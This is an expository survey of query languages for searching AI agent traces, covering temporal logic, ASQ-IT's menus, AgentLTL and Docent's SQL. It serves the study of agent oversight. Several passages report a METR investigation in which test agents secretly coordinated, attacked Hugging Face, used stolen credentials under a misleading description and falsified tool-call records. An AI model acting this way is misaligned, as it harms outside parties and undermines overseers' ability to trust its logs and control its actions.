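# Query languages that let non-experts examine the behaviour of AI agents

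## What it means to query an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts in pursuit of a goal, such as driving a simulated car, playing a game or repairing software. Agents usually leave a record of what they observed and did. A query language for agent behaviour is a notation in which a person describes the behaviour they want to see, so that a computer can search the record and return the parts that match. The people with the best reason to look are often non-experts, who have no training in logic, programming or machine learning but may know the agent's task very well. A driving instructor recognises a dangerous lane change at once, and a nurse knows which check has to come before a prescription. However, a language that can express many kinds of question usually takes longer to learn.

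### What the record contains

The simplest records come from agents that drive or play games. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) uses a highway simulator in which the agent controls one car among several. The simulator stores its state at each moment as a table of numbers giving the speed and position of the agent's car and of the few cars closest to it. The agent picks an action (speed up, slow down, change lane) and the simulator moves to the next state. A trace is the sequence of states or actions in one run. The paper's other test environment is a version of the arcade game Frogger, where the state also includes the points, the remaining lives and the terrain on each side of the frog. In both environments, the numbers have no labels for behaviour such as "overtaking" or "hesitating".

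A language-model agent combines a model that writes text with a program that lets the model use tools, such as a search engine, a file reader or a command line. It leaves a different kind of trace. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) represents each step as a tuple of four items: the name of the tool, the arguments the model passed to it, the result, and the step's position in the run. For example, the seventh step of a software agent's run might be "read_file", "billing.py", the contents of that file, and 7. The model often writes out some reasoning before the call. Testing software stores further details. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, the entry for a single model call has fields for the input messages, the available tools, the output, and any errors and retries, according to the reference page *inspect_ai.event*.

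The record matters because the outcome of a run may not show how the agent reached it. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of two agents that answer a question about a code base in identical words. One searched the code and opened the relevant file, while the other answered from memory. A test that scores only the answer would give both full marks.

### Why nobody can simply read it

A single agent run can be too long for a person to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) examines one attempt by an agent to carry out a machine-learning research project. The agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Assuming roughly three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks,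 to read them all.

Investigators in the summer of 2026 had about 1,300 such transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. In July, OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days in all, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research joined them.

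OpenAI had found most of those transcripts with a simple query, a text search for the message board's address. The search returned 1,196 runs from a test that had launched tens of thousands of agents. That was still far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysing agents also produced well over a thousand pages, so checking their work required a lot of reading too.

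Agent transcripts are hard to follow partly because they are long, but *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of events also hides the structure of the work. A tool call may depend on a file that the agent made many steps earlier, while two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. The same agent may also do the same task differently on each run, so the steps in two transcripts may not match.

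### Predicates, queries and clips

Searching a trace, the record of an agent's behaviour, first requires predicates, which are named yes-or-no properties of a single moment, such as "the car is in lane 1". Someone who knows the domain has to define each predicate in terms of the raw data. Amitai and colleagues assign each lane a range of vertical coordinates, so "lane-1" is true whenever the car's coordinate falls in the top lane's range. Their function for "behind" compares the car's horizontal position with those of the other cars in its lane. Running such functions over a whole trace turns each moment into a short list of the predicates that are true in it.

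For language-model agents, some predicates come straight from the record ("this step calls the search tool") and others need interpretation ("the agent is planning", "the agent is misleading the user"). Pilditch and colleagues' software handles the two kinds separately, using ordinary code to extract recorded facts and a model judge to supply the rest. A model judge is a language model that reads a trace and decides whether it meets a description. Pilditch and colleagues warn that several judges may agree on a label and all be wrong, and that only a comparison with an independent standard, usually the validated judgement of a human expert, can show whether the label is right.

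A query is a condition that selects clips, traces or statistics from the record. A clip is a continuous part of a trace, and the user sees it as video or text. For example, a query for driving that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4 would return short videos of the car moving across the lanes.

### How to state a condition about time

Most interesting behaviour unfolds over several moments, and predicates alone cover only one. The formal language that researchers most often use to connect them is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give its definitions. Its main operators are easiest to see on a small example. A car on a two-lane road goes through four moments, with these predicates true in each:

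| Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lane-1 | lane-1, behind | lane-1, behind, braking | lane-2 |

The car cruises in lane 1, comes up behind another car, brakes, and moves to lane 2, which is clear. In the formulas below, "→" means "if … then" and "∧" means "and". Each formula applies to the trace from moment 1 onwards.

| Operator | Meaning | A formula that holds | A formula that fails |
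|---|---|---|---|
| Always (G) | True now and at every later moment | G(braking → behind): the car brakes only at moment 3, and another car is ahead of it then | G lane-1: at moment 4 the car is in lane 2 |
| Eventually (F) | True now or at some later moment | F lane-2: true at moment 4 | F(lane-2 ∧ behind): no moment has both |
| Next (X) | A next moment exists, and the condition is true there | X behind: true at moment 2 | X lane-2: at moment 2 the car is still in lane 1 |
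| Until (U) | The second condition is true now or later, and the first is true at every moment before that | lane-1 U lane-2: lane 1 at moments 1 to 3, then lane 2 | behind U lane-2: at moment 1 the car is not behind anything |

These meanings are close to those of the English words but don't quite match them. "Until" requires the second condition to occur, so a car that stays in lane 1 for a whole uneventful run does not satisfy "lane-1 until crash", although a person might well describe it as driving in lane 1 until further notice. Whether a formula holds also depends on the starting point. The formula "behind U lane-2" fails for the full run above but holds for the clip of moments 2 to 4, so a program that searches for clips would find a match, while one that tests whole runs would not.

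Whether an agent satisfies a rule can also depend on where the recording ends. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) uses the example of a delivery robot that must charge at the very next moment whenever its battery is low, G(low → X charge). If the battery is low at the last recorded moment, the robot has broken the rule because there is no next moment, even though it may have reached the charger a second after the recording stopped. De Giacomo and Vardi also show that "always eventually" and "eventually always", which mean different things on endless traces, both depend only on the last moment of a finite trace. In the car example, both are true of lane 2, where the car ended, and false of lane 1, where it spent three of the four moments.

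### Expressivity and its price

Expressivity is the range of questions a user can state in a query language. It has three parts, and a tool can be strong in one and weak in another.

Users can ask only about what a query language's predicates can express. Lay participants who tried the query system of Amitai and colleagues said they wanted to be able to ask about speed. The highway simulator recorded the speed of every nearby car, but the system's menus didn't include it.

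A query can also combine predicates over time. A form with one field for the start of a clip and one for its end can express many of these combinations. With the LTLf operators, a user can also state what must happen in between and nest one condition inside another. But De Giacomo and Vardi note that no LTLf formula can state that a trace has an even number of moments. For much the same reason, LTLf cannot require a mirror check at every second moment, whatever happens at the others.

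Counting and comparing across runs is a separate ability. An LTLf formula is true or false of one trace, and basic LTLf has no way to report a percentage. A clip shows that the agent did something once. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent will also want to know how often it brakes late, and whether the new version does so more often than the old one. Wu and colleagues build a table of the number of calls, with a row for each run and a column for each tool. The Institute's guide *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn Inspect records into tables with one row per message or per event, ready for such counts. The tools in *Insights Generator* (2026) also include a function that uses a language model to summarise a whole group of traces. None of these tables has a built-in equivalent of LTLf's "until".

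Learnability is how quickly and reliably a newcomer learns to state and read queries correctly. Making a language more expressive can reduce its learnability, even when the addition is a single familiar word. Suppose a driving instructor wants every run in which the agent, while in lane 1, gets behind another car and stays behind it until it moves to lane 2. She can't ask for the "stays behind" part on a form with only a start and an end condition, but she is unlikely to misread the form. Adding "until" would let her ask for that part, but could also make misreading more likely.

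Her first attempt, behind U lane-2, rejects the run in the table because the car had an empty road at moment 1. The natural repair is to put "eventually" in front, giving F(behind U lane-2). This matches the run, but it also matches every other run in which the car is in lane 2 at any point, even on a deserted road, because "until" is satisfied as soon as the car is in lane 2, whether or not it was ever behind another car. The formula she needs is F(lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ (behind U lane-2)). The faulty repair is dangerous because it returns the runs she had in mind along with the others, so if she watches only a few, she may never notice the error. This example is invented, and we can learn how often people make such errors only through experiments.

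### What no query can recover

A query can find only what was recorded. In the Hugging Face case, METR believed that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing some small part, and some agents had passed files to one another through outside services. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct approximate times before it could examine when things happened. Records can also be false. METR estimates that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so that the command shown was not the one that ran. A search for a command would match these false entries as well as true ones. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better hidden ones.

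A record also doesn't cover what the agent would do in situations it never met. De Giacomo and Vardi observe that formulas of this type concern only the runs that actually happen, not those that are merely possible. A rule of the form "if this, then that" can therefore hold because its condition never arises. One of the robots in the paper by Fionda and colleagues satisfies the charging rule simply because its battery never runs low, so the user learns nothing about what the robot does with a low battery. An empty result is just as ambiguous. If a search for clips in which the agent fails to give way to an ambulance finds nothing, the agent may always give way, or no ambulance may ever have come. To find out, somebody has to run the agent again with an ambulance on the road.

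A language-model agent's transcript often contains reasoning in plain words, so a user can search for the reason the agent gave for an action. The text cannot show whether that reason caused the action, because that depends on what happened inside the model. One could test this by, for example, removing the circumstance the agent cited and seeing whether it still acts the same way. An agent's description of its own action can also mislead. METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding and inaccurate description. The AI agent that METR used to read the transcript then wrote up the episode without making the deception clear.

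### Three ways to design the language

Designers have balanced expressivity against learnability in three broad ways. Some fix one pattern in advance and let users fill in its blanks from menus, as in ASQ-IT. Others offer a richer formal language, such as AgentLTL, in which users can state more complicated rules about an agent's tool calls once they learn the notation. A third group lets users write a question in ordinary language and passes it to a model along with the transcript. The sample question in Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, a guide to the transcript-analysis tool Inspect Scout, is whether the agent showed any harmful behaviour.

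## The case for menus built on one fixed pattern

A person who builds a query from menus cannot misspell a predicate, leave a bracket open or misplace an operator, because every combination the menus offer corresponds to a valid formula. The user still has to decide what to look for, but doesn't have to learn a syntax. The fullest working example is ASQ-IT, which searches recordings of the driving and Frogger agents. Amitai and colleagues, who built it, judged that requiring lay people to learn LTLf would make the system inaccessible to them, so users never see a formula. Users choose a start, an end and a condition on what happens in between, and get back short videos of the agent.

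### From free text to drop-down menus

Before turning to menus, the designers let participants in the first of several pilot studies describe behaviour in their own words, with prompts about what would be problematic, what would be good and what they were curious to see. (The paper gives neither the number of participants nor their background.) Participants often asked which lane the car was in and where it was in relation to other cars, so the designers chose their highway predicates to cover these questions. However, the answers were often too ambiguous to use as input to a search program, and they varied widely in how much detail they gave.

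The examples Amitai and colleagues quote fail for different reasons. "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" does not specify how near a vehicle has to be. For "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", the participant did not say how many moments the Frog has to wait. "The Frog gets across the obstacle the fastest" requires a comparison between runs, so no single clip could satisfy it even if every word were defined exactly. A human assistant would ask a follow-up question in each case, but a program that only matches formulas against traces cannot.

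The designers then taught participants a small template language, which they typed into text boxes. Each query needed a start state and an end state, and could also include intermediate states or constraints. For the frog to cross the river without turning back, a participant would enter roughly "frog before river" as the start, "down" as a disallowed action and "frog above river" as the end. With ¬ for "not", the corresponding formula was:

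start-state → (¬disallowed-actions) U end-state

Participants' queries were better defined this way, but the "if … then" also matches clips that begin somewhere else. The final pattern avoids this by joining its conditions with "and".

People could still mistype a query, and they had to remember what they were allowed to type. So the designers replaced the text boxes with drop-down menus and refined the menus through further pilots.

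This history is limited evidence for menus, because Amitai and colleagues report no error rates for the three formats, so we cannot tell how much the menus improved on the typed template. Much of the improvement had already come from the template, which forced people to name a start and an end. A language model could in principle fill in the same template from a free-text question. The designers plan to explore this option but warn that it might reduce performance, because free text would not limit users' queries as the menus do.

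### What the design owes to software verification

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In one common form of verification, a program automatically checks whether a model of a system can ever break a rule, but an engineer first has to write that rule in temporal logic. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), give the example of a rule that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. The rule fits into one English sentence, but its temporal logic formula contains five nested "untils".

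Their remedy was a catalogue of patterns, which are ready-made formulas with blanks. An engineer finds the pattern that matches the rule and fills in the blanks with conditions from their own system. The catalogue has eight patterns, and each can apply to the whole run or only to part of it, such as the part after a given event. To find out whether a short catalogue could be enough, the authors collected 555 rules from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. Of these, 511 (92 per cent) fitted one of the patterns. Three simple patterns accounted for about 80 per cent of the whole collection:

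| Pattern | Meaning | Formula for a whole run | Rules out of 555 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Whenever P happens, Q follows | G(P → F Q) | 245 |
| Universality | P is true throughout | G P | 119 |
| Absence | P never happens | G ¬P | 85 |

More than half of the rules, 304, came from the authors, their collaborators and their students, who might think alike. But the most common patterns ranked in the same order among the other 251 rules, which fitted the catalogue slightly more often. The authors counted generously, accepting variants of their patterns. They also accepted several of the roughly ten rules that were clearly wrong as written, if the intended rule fitted.

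The survey therefore gives good evidence that specialists who write rules about software mostly write a few kinds of rule. It does not show that patterns make the writing easier, for them or for anyone else. Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would help people learn the notation, write faster and make fewer mistakes, but acknowledged that they had only anecdotes to support this, mostly from a master's-level course that Dwyer taught. *Events in Property Patterns*, which extends the catalogue to changes in the value of a variable, goes further, claiming in its abstract that the patterns enable non-experts to read and write formal specifications for realistic systems.

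Another comparison in the survey suggests that a catalogue can influence which rules people think of. Before they had the patterns, the authors and people they knew wrote 165 rules, 5 per cent of which applied to only part of a run. Afterwards they wrote 139, of which 33 per cent did. Some of the more complex patterns appeared only in the later group, and every later rule fitted the catalogue. Perhaps the patterns reminded people of rules they would otherwise have overlooked, or these people had learned to think in terms of their own catalogue. Menus may well have a similar effect on what users ask about an agent.

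ASQ-IT uses the same method with different patterns. Verification rules are supposed to hold in every run, and they usually make poor searches because someone searching a record usually wants clips in which something happens. For example, the rule "whenever the car brakes, it is behind another car" is true of every clip in which the car never brakes, so a search for it would return many clips of uneventful driving. Amitai and colleagues knew of no earlier LTLf patterns for this purpose, so they developed their own from the pilot studies. They also simplified the user's job by offering one pattern with a short list of options for the middle of the clip, whereas an engineer with the catalogue has to choose the right pattern before filling it in.

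The pattern is meant to be as simple as possible while covering many common queries. No survey like the one by Dwyer and colleagues provides evidence of that coverage, and the paper does not report how many of the questions from the pilots fit the final form.

Verification also has a technique called query checking, in which the computer fills in the blank. Given the pattern G(? → X fail), the program looks for a condition that is always followed by the system's failure at the next moment. The answer is a formula, and finding it is often harder than checking a complete rule. With ASQ-IT, the user fills in the blank with a guess, the computer finds clips that match it, and the user watches the clips to judge the guess.

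### Filling in the form

Before anyone can ask a question, someone has to run the agent in its simulator and record its behaviour. A domain expert's functions then turn each recorded state into a list of the predicates that are true in it. ASQ-IT keeps both the predicates, which it searches, and the original states, which it uses to make the videos. It doesn't need access to the agent's code or the reward used to train it, so it works for any agent that can run in a simulator.

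The menus group predicates by type. In the highway system, one menu specifies the car's lane and another its position relative to other cars, such as "behind" or "in front". A car can be in only one lane at a time, so a single lane menu is enough, and it prevents the user from asking for a car that starts in lanes 1 and 2 at once. A menu left blank imposes no condition, so an entirely blank form matches any clip.

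Amitai and colleagues expect users to ask several questions in a row. A user might start with clips that begin in lane 1 and end in lane 4, watch a few, and then ask for the same manoeuvre with the agent behind another car throughout. In Frogger, the designers noticed that the frog sometimes hopped downwards, away from its goal, for no apparent reason. The Frogger predicates include the agent's own actions, so a user could ask for clips in which the frog hops down even though the road immediately ahead is clear.

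Behind the form, the start and end choices become two conditions, S and E. The user can add a condition C and choose whether it changes, stays constant, or changes into another condition, D. Each choice has its own formula:

| The user's choice | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C changes | (S ∧ C) ∧ F ¬C ∧ FG E | The car starts behind another car, at some point is no longer behind one, and ends in lane 4 |
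| C stays constant | (S ∧ C) ∧ X(C U E) | The car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind one until it reaches lane 4 |
| C changes into D | (S ∧ C ∧ ¬D) ∧ F(¬C ∧ D) ∧ FG E | The car starts in lane 1 and at some point switches to lane 2 |

The first bracket in each formula fixes the opening moment. In "changes", F ¬C then requires C to be false at some moment. "Changes into" also requires D to be true at that moment, though other things may happen between C and D. "Stays constant" uses "until" to keep C true up to the end condition, and the X in front makes the clip at least two moments long.

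The combination FG E, "eventually always E", is an odd-looking way to say that E is true at the last moment of a clip. The two are equivalent because a clip is a finite trace, so no later moment can make "always E" false at that point. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) uses a more readable notation, with a special formula, "last", that is true only at the final moment.

Amitai and colleagues revised this part of the pattern. In a version from January 2023, they used F E, which requires only that E be true at some moment after the change. A clip that passed through lane 4 but finished in lane 2 could satisfy that formula. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published their peer-reviewed article in October 2024.

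### Searching forwards, then backwards

A matching clip may begin and end anywhere in a recording, so a recording of 1,000 moments contains 500,500 possible clips. Testing each one separately would be wasteful, so ASQ-IT uses a method that reads the recording at most twice.

The method depends on automata, which are simple machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. An automaton reads a trace one moment at a time, and the predicates true at each moment determine its next state. It is in an accepting state when the moments read so far satisfy the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.

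For a user's query φ, ASQ-IT first builds an automaton for "eventually φ" and runs it forwards through the recording. This automaton accepts as soon as a matching clip ends, which gives the clip's last moment. ASQ-IT then reverses the automaton for φ itself by swapping its starting and accepting states and flipping the direction of every transition. The reversed automaton reads backwards from the clip's last moment and accepts when it reaches a possible first moment.

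As an invented example, suppose a user wants clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 2, with "behind" set to "changes". The formula is (lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ FG lane-2. The recording has six moments:

| Moment | True predicates | Reading forwards | Reading backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane-1 | No possible start yet | |
| 2 | lane-1, behind | A possible start | |
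| 3 | lane-1, behind | Still behind | Lane 1 and behind: the clip starts here |
| 4 | lane-2, behind | In lane 2, but still behind | Not a start, because the car is in lane 2 |
| 5 | lane-2 | In lane 2 and no longer behind: the clip ends here | Satisfies the end condition and the change |
| 6 | lane-2 | | |

The user sees moments 3 to 5. If they had chosen "stays constant", the forward search would have stopped at moment 4, when the car reaches lane 2 with another car still ahead of it, and the user would have seen only moments 3 and 4.

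After finding a clip, the search restarts at the next moment, here moment 6, and continues to the end of the recording. Search time grows in proportion to the recording's length, provided that length is much greater than the size of the automata.

Moments 2 to 5 also match the query, but the backward search stops at the latest possible start, so the user sees less of the approach to the lane change. The search also misses any match that begins inside a clip it has already found. Neither limitation matters much to someone who wants a few examples, but someone who counted the clips could underestimate how often the behaviour occurs.

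A long clip can also match a query without showing what the user had in mind. For example, a car might leave lane 1, drive around for a while and then reach lane 4. Amitai and colleagues therefore set a minimum and a maximum clip length, mainly to remove long clips in which too much else happens.

They measured how long each step took, averaging over ten queries of varying complexity:

| Step | Average time |
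|---|---|
| Building the automaton | 1.155 seconds |
| Searching the recordings | 0.191 seconds |
| Making the video | 0.391 seconds |

The total is about 1.7 seconds, short enough for someone to ask one question after another. Building the automaton takes two-thirds of that time, and it could take much longer for longer formulas, since the number of states can grow double-exponentially with the formula's length. The fixed pattern keeps formulas short, so very long waits are less likely.

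### How a few menus produce many queries

In the driving system, users choose from 5 start positions, 5 start lanes, 6 end positions, 5 end lanes and 40 combinations of constraints. These choices multiply:

5 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 40 = 30,000 possible queries

The Frogger menus allow 10,935,000,000 queries, but a user would have only 61 options to read, even if all 40 constraint combinations were in one list. A query can describe where the frog is, what is on each side of it and which way it hops, and each additional choice multiplies the number of possible queries.

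The driving menus allow a limited number of queries, so the designers could build all the automata in advance. Building 30,000 automata at 1.155 seconds each would take just under ten hours, and users would no longer have to wait for the slowest step. Doing the same for the Frogger menus would take about 400 years.

These totals make the menus sound more expressive than they are. All 30,000 driving queries have the same shape, with a start, an end and sometimes a condition on the middle. Some can never match anything, such as a query that combines a start in lane 3 with a change from lane 1 to lane 2, because the car would have to be in both lane 3 and lane 1 at the start. Adding a menu with two options would double the total even if it added little that anyone wanted to ask. The total does show that a fixed pattern can give users far more choice than a list of ready-made questions, since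 nobody could browse a list of 30,000.

### Who decides what can be asked

One objection is that users can ask only about what the designer included, and the driving system's designer left out speed. The designer also decides what each word means. The description of "behind", for example, mentions no maximum distance. A driving instructor who chooses "behind" to find tailgating may write a well-formed query and still get clips in which the next car is far up the road.

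Amitai and colleagues reply that the limits come from the interface, not the search engine. The engine accepts any LTLf formula, so adding a type of query takes little work, as long as each new menu choice corresponds to a formula. An earlier version of the interface let users specify an intermediate state, for instance to find a zigzag in which the car starts in lane 1, visits lane 4 and returns to lane 1. The formula is lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1). The final interface doesn't have this option, but the engine could still run the query.

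This answers complaints about the pattern well, but it is less convincing about the predicates, because a formula can only combine predicates that somebody has defined. A programmer could easily add one for speed by choosing a threshold, since the data are already there. A predicate for "risky" driving would be much harder to add, because people would first have to agree on what counts as risky. The designers leave such abstract queries to future work. In both cases, a non-expert has to wait for someone else to extend the menus.

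Extending the menus also makes the form more complicated. If the designers restored the intermediate state and gave it the same 6 positions and 5 lanes as the end state, the number of possible queries would rise from 30,000 to 900,000. The engine could handle any of them, but every user would have two more menus to understand, even those who only wanted to see a lane change. The designers suggest offering more options to experts and fewer to lay people.

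## The case for richer formal languages

The argument for a richer formal language is that menus leave out the questions people most want to ask, so an exact notation is worth the time it takes to learn. The argument's strength depends on what people want to know about an agent, and the users of ASQ-IT provide a little direct evidence of that.

### What ASQ-IT's users asked for

Amitai and colleagues collected requests from two groups who had tried the driving menus. The 38 lay participants, recruited online, mostly wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars. Some also wanted to set the positions of the other cars or the length of the videos. When asked which situations interested them, whether or not the menus could express them, they mostly named critical ones, such as an obstacle on the road, a lane merge, an emergency vehicle or another car braking. The other group,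 eight graduate students with some AI training, had used ASQ-IT to look for a fault in a driving agent. They asked for more predicates, intermediate states, several constraints in one query, a "not in" option and a way to compare two queries side by side.

A richer query language would meet only some of these requests. In LTLf, "not in lane 1" is ¬lane-1, and one formula can combine several constraints. For example, G behind ∧ G ¬lane-1 ∧ F lane-4 matches clips in which the car stays behind another car throughout, never enters lane 1 and visits lane 4 at some point. But speed and distance would need new predicates, and comparing two queries often means counting their results, which basic LTLf cannot do.

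Amitai and colleagues consider the critical situations complex or impossible to express in LTLf. For some of them, the obstacle again seems to be missing predicates. If a programmer defined "ahead-brakes", true whenever the next car in the lane is braking, then F(lane-1 ∧ ahead-brakes ∧ X lane-2) would find runs in which the agent moves out of lane 1 as the car ahead brakes. Situations involving an emergency vehicle are harder to express, because the simulator would have to include one.

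The lay participants also said that they would generally prefer fewer options, although the features they requested would add more.

### What people ask robots and other AI systems

Research on explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, has produced larger collections of questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a bank of nine types of typical questions by working out which ones existing explanation techniques could answer. Four types are about the system's training data, output, performance and overall logic. The other five are "why", "why not", "what if", which changes to a case would alter the result, and which would leave it the same.

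They then collected 170 user questions from interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. The bank covered 124 of them. Another 22, such as a request for a summary of an article, did not apply to AI products in general, and the remaining 24 led to five new forms of question.

The bank is weak evidence about what non-experts want to ask about agents, because it draws on the technical literature and on professionals' reports about users. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists only a few studies that had used the bank to study users' needs empirically, including one that surveyed twenty users of a bird-identification app. None of the nine types is about the order of events, perhaps because the bank mainly deals with predictions about single cases, such as whether a delivery will be late.

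In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 potential users, recruited online, a mixture of short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and asked what questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. Only 33 participants reported ever having interacted with a robot, and four had programmed one. The participants produced 1,893 usable questions, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories.

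More than a third of the questions fell into categories that mostly concern facts a good record would contain. Details of how the robot did the task made up 21.4 per cent, the state of the surroundings 8.1 per cent, and time 6.5 per cent. "Why" questions, the main concern of research on explainable AI, made up 9.8 per cent. Participants also rated how important their own questions were. Of the 12 categories, "why" questions had the second-lowest average rating, and questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing, had the highest. People with little experience of robots asked relatively more questions about simple facts.

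Some of these everyday questions are about order. One participant asked, "Did you check the smoke alarm was functional before you started cooking?" This can be written in LTLf as ¬cooking U alarm-check, which rules out any cooking before the check. But many other questions are about a single fact, such as the temperature at which the robot cooked the food, which a user could look up in a log without any temporal operator. The study supports keeping detailed records more clearly than it supports temporal logic. It also can't show how often people want to search many runs, because participants asked about a single task they had just seen or read about.

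### When, why, why not and what if

Suppose a driving agent brakes on an empty road. A user might search for every time it has done this, using the query braking ∧ ¬behind. The user might also ask why it braked, why it didn't keep its speed, or what it would have done in the next lane. A richer query language helps directly with the search, but only indirectly with the other questions.

Someone who asks "why" wants to know the cause. If every clip of braking on an empty road came from lane 4, the lane would be a plausible cause, but the real one could be a feature of those moments for which nobody had defined a predicate. A "why not" question compares the agent's choice with an alternative, and 28 per cent of the "why" questions collected by Wachowiak and colleagues named an alternative. If a "what if" question concerns a situation that never occurred, someone has to create that situation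 and run the agent again. According to Amitai and colleagues, Rupprecht and colleagues (2019) automated part of this work by using a generative model to invent situations that might expose an agent's weaknesses.

With a trace of ordinary software, people can answer some questions about why something did or didn't happen. *Tracers for debugging and program exploration* (Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel, 2026) describes the Whyline, a tool that does this for Java programs. This works because the trace shows which statements led to a result. When an agent controlled by a neural network brakes, the trace of its states and actions contains no such statements.

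Hayes and Shah (2017) took another approach, in which the computer finds the conditions under which the agent takes an action the user names. As Amitai and colleagues describe it, the user fills in a fixed template to ask when or why the agent takes that action. The program then looks for a short Boolean expression (predicates combined with "and", "or" and "not") that covers most of the relevant states, and puts it into words.

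Suppose an agent braked at 100 recorded moments, 95 when it was close behind another car and five when the road was empty. The answer might be "I brake when I am close behind another car". That is brief and mostly right, but it leaves out the five times the agent braked on an empty road, which are more worrying. The method also needs access to the agent's code and demonstrations that a programmer has annotated. Hayes and Shah showed it on example cases without a user study.

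Query checking, a verification technique that goes back at least to Chan (2000), is more general because the blank can be part of a temporal formula. In the earlier four-moment run, which ends with the car in lane 2, "braking" fits the pattern G(? → X lane-2) because the car brakes only at the moment immediately before it reaches lane 2. "Behind" doesn't fit, because the car is behind another car at moment 2 but is still in lane 1 at moment 3.

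A condition that never occurs also fits, so a useful tool has to prefer the answers that apply most widely. Even "braking" might fit this one run by coincidence. An answer from a recording holds only for the runs in it. Chan's technique examines a model of the whole system, so its answer holds for every run the model allows.

### Docent Query Language: runs as a database

Three recent languages search the messages and tool calls of language-model agents. One of them will look familiar to anyone who has worked with databases. Transluce's *Docent Query Language (DQL)* is the documentation for the query language of Docent, a tool for exploring agent runs. DQL is a read-only part of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and it gives access to four tables:

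| Table | What each row describes | Some of its columns |
|---|---|---|
| agent_runs | One run | Name, time of recording, metadata |
| transcripts | One transcript within a run | The run it belongs to, the messages, metadata |
| transcript_groups | A group of transcripts | Name, parent group, metadata |
| judge_results | A judge's result for one run | The rubric (the written criteria), its version, the output |

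The metadata are labels that users attach to their runs, such as the model's name or whether the task succeeded. A query names the columns to return, the table to take them from and the conditions to apply. This invented example finds runs with more than five transcripts:

```
SELECT agent_run_id, COUNT(id)
FROM transcripts
GROUP BY agent_run_id
HAVING COUNT(id) > 5
```

The third line groups the transcripts by run, and the last keeps only the runs with more than five transcripts. DQL can also compute averages and percentiles, rank rows and combine tables, for example to compare the scores that judges gave two models. ASQ-IT's menus and basic LTLf can do none of this.

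A DQL query can read only one collection of runs, and the server returns at most 10,000 rows, even if the user asks for more. A list of all the runs from a test with tens of thousands of agents would therefore be incomplete. DQL also compares metadata values as text unless the user converts them to numbers. In text order "900" comes after "1000", because 9 comes after 1, so a search for response times above 1,000 milliseconds would also return one of 900, with no error message.

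The table stores all the messages in a transcript in a single cell. Transluce's worked examples include queries that filter and count metadata, transcripts and judges' results, but none that search for one tool call following another.

### ProcGrep and AgentLTL: the order of actions

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) introduces ProcGrep, a software library for searching the runs of coding agents, as a way to study how agents work as well as whether they succeed. A user writes a specification with named fields, which can set a sequence of actions, the largest gap allowed between them, a minimum number of occurrences, or an action that must be absent before another. One published specification rewards an agent for making at least two searches or file reads before its first edit and for running a test within five steps of an edit, and penalises it for making five edits in a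 row.

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, uses temporal formulas. For example, G(search → F cite) means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. The basic conditions in a formula can also refer to a call's arguments or return value, and programmers can add their own yes-or-no functions.

AgentLTL also has quantifiers, such as "for every file". Take a rule that an agent must write back each file it reads. In plain LTLf, the person writing the rule would have to know the file names in advance and write a formula for each. AgentLTL collects the names from the trace. If the agent read billing.py and users.py, the program checks a separate copy of the rule for each. Elkoussy and Perez also use quantifiers to check that every file path, identifier and number in an agent's final answer appeared in the output of some tool.

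An exact rule can do more than search. AgentLTL can score a finished run by adding up the weights of the rules it broke:

score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

If three rules have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the agent breaks only the last, its score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The program can also check some rules before each tool call and block a call that would break one. It cannot check G(search → F cite) this way, because the citation might still come later, so it checks that rule after the run ends. In a test on seven language models, blocking a bad call once with a warning improved compliance for five.

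### One request in three notations

Oderinwale illustrates ProcGrep with a request in English for recent runs by one model in which the agent searched the project, read several files, made an edit and submitted its work without testing it. The request combines several kinds of condition, and the table shows which of them each notation can express. This assumes that someone has defined a predicate for each kind of tool call and, for SQL, built a database table with one row per call.

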